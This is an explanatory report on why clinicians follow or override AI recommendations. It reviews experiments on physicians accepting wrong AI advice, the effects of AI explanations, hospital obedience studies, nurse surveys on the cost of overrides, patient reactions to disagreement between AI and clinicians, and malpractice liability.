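A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation might later discover the error from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

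The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 out of 100 on the researchers' scale. In the second experiment, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
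| **Experiment 1: drug equally effective for both (true score 50)** | | |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Experiment 2: drug useless for both (true score 0)** | | |
| Share of patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, many "low sensitivity" patients missed a treatment that would have helped them. The physicians' average estimate for this group was almost exactly right, but they wrongly thought that the drug worked better for the others. They made a larger error in the second experiment, where they came to believe that both the drug and the classification were useful when neither was.

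The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, a typical participant left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to estimate how such patients did without the drug. In the second, the typical participant left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, of whom roughly 13 would have recovered without it. Despite this considerable evidence against the drug, physicians gave it an average rating of 47 for this group.

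Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how they distributed the drug.

Unlike most of the other experiments, this one recorded the physicians' beliefs as well as their actions, and the two mostly matched. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no earlier opinion to abandon, and nothing in their effectiveness ratings suggests that they followed the labels against their better judgement. The results are consistent with the physicians failing to notice the error.

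These findings may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study that did not present the classification as AI-based. The new experiments also had no comparison group without labels. The physicians had no medical history, test results or information about whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed it had been.

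*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a diagnostic simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely and incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. This study is separate from the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, whose two samples also total 223 physicians but which had no unaided baseline.

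### Whether explanations expose the error or sell it

Developers often add explanations so that users can check an AI's reasoning. A good explanation should reveal the weakness in a wrong answer, but it may also make that answer more convincing.

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to follow the AI system CORA, whether it was right or wrong, when they thought its cited sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. When only CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9 percent of cases if they thought the sources supported it, compared with 34 percent if they did not.

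The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so these differences do not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, even though they were instructed to judge the citations separately from the answer. Even so, the pattern makes citations a doubtful safeguard, because they may have helped physicians reject wrong answers that looked unsupported but not those that seemed to have a source.

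The largest comparison of explanation types is a study of skin images published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the influential parts of the picture, or an explanation written by a language model.

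DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right, more than the other formats it compares. When the AI was wrong, the explanations reduced accuracy by 21.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the AI's answer alone. They also often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

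Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that physicians resisted wrong advice better, and their accuracy held steady even when the advice came with a convincing rationale. Written explanations did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone. DHInsights reports that accuracy improved by 17.7 percent with explanations and 25.8 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

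Despite this resistance, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, especially when it came with a written explanation. This makes the result less different from those of Gaube and colleagues and the mammogram study, because the advice came first in both of those studies too. Image readers who see the explanation first may look for the features it mentions, instead of comparing it with a diagnosis they have already made.

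Other experiments differ on whether explaining the AI's predictions helps clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone. That comparison covers overall accuracy, which can improve even if explanations don't help clinicians spot the AI's mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

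In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that tested how explanations of AI advice affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong. In two others, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in it. In a broader review of 140 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found many reports of better accuracy or interpretability, but also evidence that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

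These counts cannot settle whether hospitals should use explanations, because the types of explanation differ too much. A heat map shows where the software found its evidence, so a radiologist can look there, whereas a fluent paragraph may contain nothing that the reader can check. The most useful studies report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes every answer more persuasive will look beneficial whenever the AI is usually right.

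### Experience, specialty and attitude

In the mammogram study, more experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In the Nature Medicine study, medical students deferred to incorrect advice more than practising physicians did. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists were less susceptible than other physicians, but within each group, none of the personal characteristics they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted susceptibility.

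Findings on expertise are mixed partly because "expert" can mean someone with many years in practice or someone trained in the particular task. An internist with 20 years of experience may have read far fewer chest X-rays than a young radiologist. Jackson and colleagues note that the definition varied between studies. They found 34 studies that examined expertise, ten of which looked at its effect on clinicians' decisions. Five of those ten found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies looked specifically at incorrect advice and found experts less likely to follow it.

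Following AI advice less often is not always better. Experts are more often right on their own, so they should reject advice that contradicts them more often, but they will then miss some corrections. In the review, six studies found that AI improved performance more for non-experts, nine found similar gains for both groups, and two found larger gains for experts. When experts gain less, average accuracy alone does not show whether they rejected good advice or had fewer mistakes to correct.

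Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less, one in which clinicians who trusted technology more also agreed with the AI more, and one that found no effect of attitudes on decisions. None of the 45 studies tested whether attitudes affected clinicians' performance with the AI. Sceptical clinicians may reject more wrong advice only because they reject more advice overall.

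The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a much larger experiment outside medicine, in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct errors when they viewed AI favourably or when a correction took extra effort. The effect of effort may matter more to hospitals, because reducing the work an override takes is easier than changing staff opinions.

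In the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that separated correct from incorrect AI output, wrong advice often reduced performance. But participants tended to agree with wrong advice less than with correct advice, and often felt less confident in the decisions they made with it. Gaube and colleagues had earlier found the same drop in confidence. Some clinicians seem to sense that something is wrong without acting on it, although the difficulty of a case could also lower their confidence.

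### What physicians said they would have decided without the AI

Most experiments record only the final answer. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) also asked physicians whether they would have decided differently without the AI, which comes closer to measuring private disagreement. They gave 420 primary care physicians in the United States a fictional patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral, read about an AI tool, and then received its randomly assigned recommendation. They answered the question about deciding without the AI after making a final decision.

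| Physician's first view | AI's recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Treat | Do not treat | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| Treat | Treat | 4.5% | 6.8% |

("Treat" here means prescribing the antidepressant or making the referral.)

In the first row, two-thirds of the physicians who had decided against treatment switched when the AI recommended it, but barely a quarter said the AI had made the difference. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians were less aware of the AI's influence, or less willing to admit it. They also suggest that declining a recommended treatment may feel legally riskier than adding one.

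The percentages and confidence intervals published for that row fit a group of only 30 physicians, of whom 20 switched and 8 said they would otherwise have decided differently. The third row, which fits a group of about 181, shows the opposite gap, with more physicians saying that the AI had made a difference than had actually changed their decision. If the question measured hidden influence, the answers of some physicians who kept their decision are hard to interpret. Some physicians also switched when the AI agreed with them, so not every change in the first row was necessarily a response to the AI.

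The question also doesn't show whether physicians who followed the AI agreed with it. A physician whom the AI had convinced and one who switched while still thinking the drug unnecessary could both truthfully say that they would have decided differently without the AI.

The study also doesn't directly measure how often physicians follow wrong advice. In its vignettes, the physician and the AI disagreed, but the study didn't establish who was correct, so some physicians who switched may have improved their decision. Its main contribution is evidence that the content of a recommendation matters, since physicians gave way much more readily when the AI proposed doing something, as a sepsis alert does, than when it proposed doing nothing.

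### What vignettes leave out

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Most were surveys or laboratory simulations, and only three recruited nurses, who receive many of the risk alerts in hospitals. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used static written cases or structured tasks. A written case already contains the relevant facts, but a clinician with a patient has to decide which questions to ask, and an early AI suggestion could change those questions.

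Online experiments without real patients could overstate or understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice at work. Participants may check less carefully because nobody will be hurt, which would make them follow wrong advice more often. But they are also usually free of interruptions and have agreed to think about the AI for an hour, which could make them more careful than on a busy shift.

The limited evidence from practice is also mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, so the AI did not change patient outcomes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary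 heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The figures don't show whether anyone had doubted the incorrect diagnoses.

Vignette studies also leave out the pressures of working in a hospital. Participants have no charge nurse who has already given an order, no physician to wake for permission, and no risk of being disciplined or sued over a missed diagnosis. This matters little when a study tests whether people notice errors in an image. But it removes most of the likely causes of compliance without agreement, so a low rate of such compliance in a vignette study would not show that it is rare on a ward.

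Researchers have seldom measured how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice, even in simplified conditions. Only two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured how often participants agreed with incorrect advice, and only five recorded attitudes, actions and performance together. The attitudes were mostly trust in the AI, confidence, and opinions of its usefulness. Strong and colleagues found a similar emphasis. Of their 140 studies, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. A nurse can generally trust an alert and still think it is wrong about a particular patient. In a typical vignette study, Melissa Beebe could simply have answered that her patient did not have sepsis, and the researchers would have recorded that she resisted the AI.

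## Why do clinicians who disagree with the AI give way?

When a clinician follows an AI recommendation they still believe is wrong, something other than persuasion must explain the decision. The likely explanations are doubt about their own judgement, difficulty putting bedside evidence into words, rank, the consequences of an override at work, and the patient's reaction. Researchers have tested some of these much better than others. Experiments on obedience in hospitals go back to the 1960s, but people gave the orders. Experiments on how patients react when a doctor and an AI disagree are recent and use imagined or simulated consultations. Most of the remaining evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which clinicians describe what they feel able to do.

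### Self-doubt before a source with more data

A clinician who disagrees with the AI may still grant it some epistemic authority. For example, a doctor may think a patient does not have sepsis, yet suppose that software trained on thousands of records has picked up something she missed. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, explains that people credit medical AI with this authority because of its broad database and training. They may then feel compelled to follow its output, especially when they cannot see how the system produced it.

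Such doubt is reasonable when the AI has been right in most past disagreements and the clinician has no extra information about the new case. It becomes a mistake when the clinician knows something about the patient that isn't in the AI's data. Adam Hart may have had such information when he found the dialysis catheter.

The interview evidence that self-doubt leads physicians to give way is weak. For *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine*, Lorenzini, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 people who dealt with medical AI in their work and analysed the 30 interviews that contained stories about it. They report a concern that physicians might find an outstanding tool intimidating and struggle to override it even when they disagreed. Their supporting quote, "Can you even win, so to speak?", came from a philosopher. Only nine of the 30 participants had a medical background, and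 all held senior positions. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and much of what participants said was prediction. One legal expert, for example, expected physicians to be cautious with AI at first and perhaps to lose autonomy over five to 15 years as they grew used to it.

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen did not defer to the AI as this account would predict. Hildt describes a system that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial where dispatchers were free to ignore its alerts, they did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests with the system than without it.

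Theorists expect people to defer most when a tool is opaque and time is short, and the dispatchers faced both conditions. Hildt suggests that they doubted the system's authority, perhaps because it offered no explanation or because nobody had proved its value in practice. It also raised fairly many false alerts, and an alert was easy to ignore. No study has examined the dispatchers' reasons. Since the system missed fewer cardiac arrests than they did, it probably deserved more weight than they gave it.

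Seniority may also affect how much authority a clinician sees in a tool. Hildt discusses software that sorts adults with possible ADHD into straightforward cases for junior clinicians and complex ones for senior clinicians. She places the software's epistemic authority between that of the two groups. A junior clinician has much less experience than a senior psychiatrist to weigh against the tool's answer, but it is still unclear whether juniors rely on it too heavily.

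### An impression against a number

A nurse who disagrees with a risk score often has to convince someone else, and the score is easier to pass on than her reasons. Suppose she thinks a patient is recovering because he sat up by himself and answered her faster than yesterday, while the software puts his risk of deterioration at 82 percent. A physician on the telephone can compare 82 with the alert threshold, but he has no scale for the changes she noticed and did not see them himself. Hildt writes that people explain their judgements through concepts, meanings and experience, which are hard to reconcile with numbers and probabilities.

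A precise number can also rest on poor data. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) quotes an emergency physician who complained of "a ridiculous amount" of garbage in recorded vital signs. A score based on a loose sensor's reading looks as exact on the screen as one based on a good reading.

TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm. In it, 56 percent said that managers treated AI output as objective despite missing context, and about 55 percent said that AI dashboards replaced direct discussion of the clinical context.

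Those figures are nurses' opinions of their managers and do not establish that clinicians who struggle to explain themselves give way more often. Asking for reasons is also useful, because an impression that nobody can explain is sometimes wrong. A clear explanation does not guarantee that others will listen, either. Hart could say exactly why the fluids were dangerous for his patient, but his supervisor still told him to go ahead.

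### Rank and obedience

An authority gradient is the difference in rank or perceived expertise that makes it hard for one team member to challenge another. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can question or dissent without being punished or humiliated. The two can vary separately. A consultant may far outrank a newly qualified nurse, but the nurse can still question a dose if she has seen colleagues do so without suffering for it.

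In the classic hospital experiment on deference, from 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger telephone nurses on their wards, claim to be a doctor, and ask for 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. He promised to sign the order later. The researchers had invented the drug and placed a labelled bottle in the medicine cabinet. The order was for an overdose of a drug that was not on the approved list, and hospital guidelines forbade nurses to give it in those circumstances. Of the 22 nurses, 21 would have given it.

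This result combines nurses who doubted the order with any who trusted the doctor and gave the dose little thought, so it does not directly measure compliance without agreement. Hofling's team also compared nurses' written reactions to such a situation with what nurses did in the real one. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, uses the study to illustrate how people in an actual situation may act against their better judgement.

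When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, only two of 18 nurses obeyed. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports the researchers' explanation that nurses who understood what an overdose would do could more easily justify defying the doctor. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards, gives the drug as Valium and adds that the nurses could talk to their peers. Because the researchers changed both conditions, the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowing the drug from the effect of being able to talk to peers.

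Both conditions also matter when the recommendation comes from an AI. A nurse who receives an unexplained risk score is in some ways in the same position as the nurses in the Astroten study, because she has little independent knowledge of what the score means or how often it is wrong. She is closer to the nurses of 1977 if she knows why the usual treatment would harm this patient and has a colleague to consult.

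Research outside hospitals also suggests that obedience depends heavily on the situation. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent continued to the maximum voltage. The rate varied with the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness and consistency, with group pressure to disobey, and with the distance between experimenter and volunteer. A hospital's alert has some of the same features, because the hospital has approved it and it repeats the same instruction every time. But this is only an analogy, since Milgram's volunteers took their orders from a person.

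### How a protocol turns advice into an order

A protocol attached to a sepsis alert can specify the next step, who must take it and how soon. A nurse who doesn't act on the alert has then departed from the protocol and must explain why. In practice, the alert is an instruction to the nurse, even though the developer and the hospital can truthfully say that the output is advice and that clinicians make the decisions.

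This use of protocols is older than hospital AI. *Whistle-blowing and duty of candour in the National Health Service*, a historical comparison, reports that British hospitals in the 1960s expected nurses to obey their superiors automatically and could discipline them for questioning instructions, even when the nurses were trying to improve care. It associates unquestioning obedience today with rigid protocols and care pathways. Experts write these in advance and managers monitor whether staff follow them, so staff have little room to adapt care to a particular patient. But a protocol can be right when a nurse's objection is wrong, and its designers usually want to stop people who feel unsure from causing delays.

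Researchers have seen a similar arrangement with AI in Danish hospitals. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* calls it "AI-as-decider mode" and associates it with triage tools, automated prioritisation and structured decision-support protocols. The AI makes the decision, and the human relays it or carries it out. The article accepts that this is often a rational way to organise work, but warns of tension when clinicians must answer for decisions they did not fully shape. It gives no figures for how common the arrangement is.

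Nurses face this problem more often than senior physicians because a nurse who disagrees with a protocol generally has to obtain a different order, while a physician can usually write one. Darla and colleagues asked clinicians about fluids, antibiotics and other treatments for a sepsis case, but excluded nurses because such decisions might be outside their scope of practice.

The custom of deferring to senior staff adds to the formal limits. In *Preconditions for successful guideline implementation*, a study of oncology nurses, one participant said that in her hospital whatever the physician says is "absolutely right". Another found it very difficult to say no to conservative senior staff. These nurses also doubted their ability to judge whether a guideline applied to an individual patient, so rank and self-doubt may reinforce each other.

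Trainees have even less standing, and the people they would contradict provide their assessments and references. *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students' experiences with compliance behaviours* found that almost all participants had experienced obedience and conformity during their training. Most had obeyed an instruction partly because they did not believe anyone would hold them personally responsible for the result. They could name some causes of compliance, but often did not think they could depart from an instruction for the patient's benefit. The study did not concern AI, but an alert with a protocol gives trainees the same opportunity to pass responsibility upwards.

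Senior staff may not realise how little influence nurses feel they have. The Becker's ASC article *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* reports a 2026 survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 41 percent of nurses said their views were rarely or never reflected in decisions about AI, while only 19 percent of physicians thought this was true of nurses. The question was about choosing and managing AI tools, so it does not measure how either group responds to a particular recommendation.

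### What an override costs at work

Clinicians usually don't have to explain why they followed a recommendation, but overriding one can take time and attract attention. In the Black Book survey, 57 percent of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58 percent said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT or compliance staff. Just over half (51 percent) said that AI-derived data fed into performance reviews or coaching. A nurse in that position has a reason to comply with a doubtful recommendation even if nobody has threatened her.

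According to TechTarget, only 38 percent of the nurses surveyed "feel safe overriding with AI". "Safe" could refer to their own position or to the patient. Some may have had staffing decisions in mind, since 59 percent worked with staffing and acuity algorithms. The other 62 percent did not necessarily feel unsafe, because some may have been undecided.

The sample is also small. Even if the 202 nurses had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 31 to 45 percent. Black Book Research sells market research, though it describes itself in *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* as a source of "unbiased, crowdsourced" evaluations of healthcare technology. Crowdsourced respondents may differ from nurses in general. The survey is therefore useful evidence of the kinds of burdens nurses perceive, but much weaker evidence of how many nurses bear them.

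Some nurses appear to avoid these consequences without openly disagreeing. Forty-nine percent used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52 percent had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss. If those answers reflect what nurses do, a hospital that counts only formal overrides will miss much of its staff's disagreement with the software.

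*A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* identifies legal threat and job prestige as nurses' main concern when they carry out ordinary medical orders. The nurses documented each step carefully to protect themselves against legal challenges, and they tended to conceal their errors. On busy wards they sometimes skipped their usual double-checks and carried out orders by routine. An AI system that records every departure from a plan could intensify these fears.

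Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors in AI output. Sixteen interviews cannot show how widespread this problem is, but they suggest it is not confined to American hospitals or to nurses.

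### Evidence from unions and AI critics

American nurses' unions have published some of the most critical findings. National Nurses United found in an early 2024 survey with more than 2,300 responses that 60 percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, although the union accepts that AI could help them. Its members are likely to know its position before they answer its surveys. Distrusting an employer is also different from believing that one may not override a recommendation, which the union measured in its earlier survey of 1,042 nurses.

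The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) in November 2026. The report argues that hospitals are introducing AI in a rapid, haphazard and seemingly covert way, with significant risks for workers and patients. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the software that scheduled her shift. A shift schedule is not a clinical recommendation, but clinicians can face the same problem with one when the person with the right to override it is somewhere in the organisation but out of their reach.

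According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the report is based on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60 nurses. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, so the report does not independently confirm the union's surveys. HCA Healthcare, a hospital company whose scheduling software the nurses criticised, objected that comments from 16 union-affiliated people were not a reasonable measure of the tool's impact. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the experiences are, but defend the method on the grounds that little independent research on these tools exists.

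Sources without a union's stake also find low confidence in AI among nurses. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, which presents a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, reports that 22 percent of nurses trust AI tools to support safe patient care. Forty percent said nurses had no meaningful input into how their employers selected the tools. Nurses who had no say in choosing a tool may also not know whom to tell when it is wrong, but the survey did not cover this.

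### Patients who hear two opinions

A clinician who overrides an AI may have to explain the disagreement to the patient. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay (2025) tested how people respond by asking 1,606 US adults to imagine they had been scanned for lung cancer and randomly assigning them to one of four results. "Low risk" meant a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1 to 2 percent chance of cancer and a repeat scan in six months. "Medium risk" meant a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5 to 15 percent chance of cancer and immediate further imaging.

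| Result that participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the follow-up that the radiologist recommended | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| AI and radiologist: both low risk | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| AI: low risk; radiologist: medium risk | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| AI: medium risk; radiologist: low risk | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

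The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, the radiologist reported the same nodule and gave the same advice. When the AI rated the risk higher than the radiologist did, the share of participants who chose to follow that advice was 15 percentage points lower, and participants rated the radiologist lower. Overall, they did not penalize a radiologist who rated the risk higher than the AI did.

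Participants' general attitudes to medicine explain part of this. Those who prefer to do everything possible disagreed especially strongly with the radiologist who saw less risk than the AI. Those who prefer as little intervention as possible disagreed with the radiologist who saw more risk, but they did not support the one who saw less risk significantly more than other participants did.

The experiment suggests why a doctor might order a scan they think unnecessary. Accepting the AI's more cautious reading avoids an awkward conversation, but the patient may have a test they don't need. This would fit Ryan and colleagues' finding that physicians gave way far more readily when an AI recommended treatment than when it advised against it. But Madanay studied members of the public in a hypothetical situation and did not test whether radiologists foresee the penalty or change their decisions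 because of it. Patients who know their doctor might also react less strongly.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a smaller experiment that found a related effect in mental health care. In it, 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that played a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor lazier, but only if Dr. Alex had seemed human-like to them. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. Since the doctor was itself an AI, the experiment is weak evidence of how patients would react to a physician in the same room.

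Patients also say they want doctors to have the last word. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, reported in HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026), 56 percent said they would be comfortable with an AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9 percent wanted such decisions made without a doctor's review. But patients who support a doctor's right to override an AI may still doubt a doctor who does so, particularly one who recommends less care.

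In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36 percent of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with that arrangement. HealthDay calls the difference a 20-point gap, although one figure is a share of patients and the other a share of doctors. Doctors seem to misjudge patients' views of AI, so patients may not see a disagreement the way doctors fear.

### Moral distress

Moral distress is what people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but rules or superiors stop them from doing it. A clinician who follows an AI recommendation despite disagreeing with it is in this position. A clinician who never noticed the AI's error may feel regret if they learn of it later, but they had no conflict at the time.

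The study of health professional students links moral distress to obedience. Participants often placed responsibility on the person who gave the instruction. This may protect someone legally, but the study found that students who obeyed in this way could still suffer moral distress, and it argues that a moral duty to object remains when something inappropriate seems to be happening. Participants also reported fewer episodes of obedience when asked about longer periods, perhaps because they had forgotten some or because forgetting protects people from distress. Surveys that ask nurses about a whole career with AI alerts may undercount such episodes for the same reasons.

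Direct evidence about AI is scarcer. Some nurses told National Nurses United that AI had prompted them to act against patients' interests, which is close to a cause of moral distress, but the published results do not measure the distress itself. In the Black Book survey, 21 percent of respondents were very likely and 27 percent somewhat likely to look for a role with less AI until the technology matures, but they may have wanted to escape surveillance or extra work as much as any moral conflict. Clinicians can also feel moral distress after following a correct alert if they believed it was wrong.

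### Clinicians who say they override freely

Many clinicians describe themselves as willing to overrule an AI. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 and interviewed 11, six of them nurses. A nurse practitioner said that clinicians should be able to override any tool meant to support them. A nurse said she trusted AI only 50 percent and still worked through the reasoning herself. An emergency physician described his approach as "trust, but verify". Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that asked them to opt in to a recommended change over one that required them to opt out.

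These statements are more about what the clinicians want from AI than what they have done with it. The researchers used mock alerts and hypothetical cases, and only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Darla and colleagues also acknowledge that several of them work on the trial that supplied the mock alerts, which could have biased them in favour of such tools.

The survey suggests that clinicians are most likely to disagree with AI about the sickest patients. Three-quarters of respondents trusted AI for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44 percent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Protocols for the sickest patients are often the most urgent, so clinicians may have the least time to object when they trust the software least.

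Other accounts describe clinicians using independent judgment as part of ordinary work. INSEAD Knowledge reports that clinicians in Danish hospitals often made their own assessment before consulting the AI, to preserve their sense of being in charge. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge*, the chief nursing informatics officer of Summa Health in Ohio says that nurses there have the final say on interpretation and verify AI output before any change in care. That is a manager's description of the policy, and staff may understand it differently. UC Davis also described its policy as permissive, but Melissa Beebe did not understand it that way.

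A think tank convened by the American Nurses Association says nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. That it has to demand this suggests that many nurses do not yet have this authority, or are not sure that they do.

Some nurses find that AI increases their freedom. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that in the Elsevier survey, 53 percent of 692 nurses believed AI tools give them more choice and 51 percent found them empowering. Only 41 percent used AI for work, so some of those answers must express expectations. The tools also differ from sepsis alerts, since a nurse who opens a search tool herself can close it without asking anyone. Forty percent of nurses used clinical AI to search the medical literature and 40 percent for documentation, compared with 33 percent for decision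 support.

The accounts differ partly because some clinicians can override the software by carrying on with their own work, while others have to stop someone else's plan. Hofling's comparison of written and real reactions is a reason to be cautious about what both groups say. A nurse who tells an interviewer that she would overrule an alert might not do so after a charge nurse has given the order, and one who believes she cannot override it might find that the physician agrees with her when she calls.

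## How does the law affect the decision to override?

A clinician who overrides an AI recommendation faces two legal risks. The patient may sue if the decision turns out badly, and the employer may discipline the clinician for making it. Malpractice law governs the first risk and employment law the second, so a statute that reduces one can leave the other unchanged.

### Four cases in malpractice law

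A patient who sues for negligence generally must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses usually describe this standard to the court, and guidelines and hospital protocols are often used as evidence of it. A court should judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time, which is also how to judge whether an override was appropriate.

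An AI recommendation does not replace the standard of care. A clinician can be negligent in following the recommendation or in overriding it, and the risk of liability depends on whether the recommendation was correct.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Low risk. A bad outcome could still lead to a claim, especially if the treatment was unusual. | High risk if the patient comes to harm. The hospital's records show a warning that the clinician rejected. |
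| **AI is wrong** | Substantial risk if the patient comes to harm and a competent colleague would have noticed the error. The developer or hospital may share the liability. | Low malpractice risk, because the patient avoids the AI's error. The employer may still object if the clinician departed from a protocol. |

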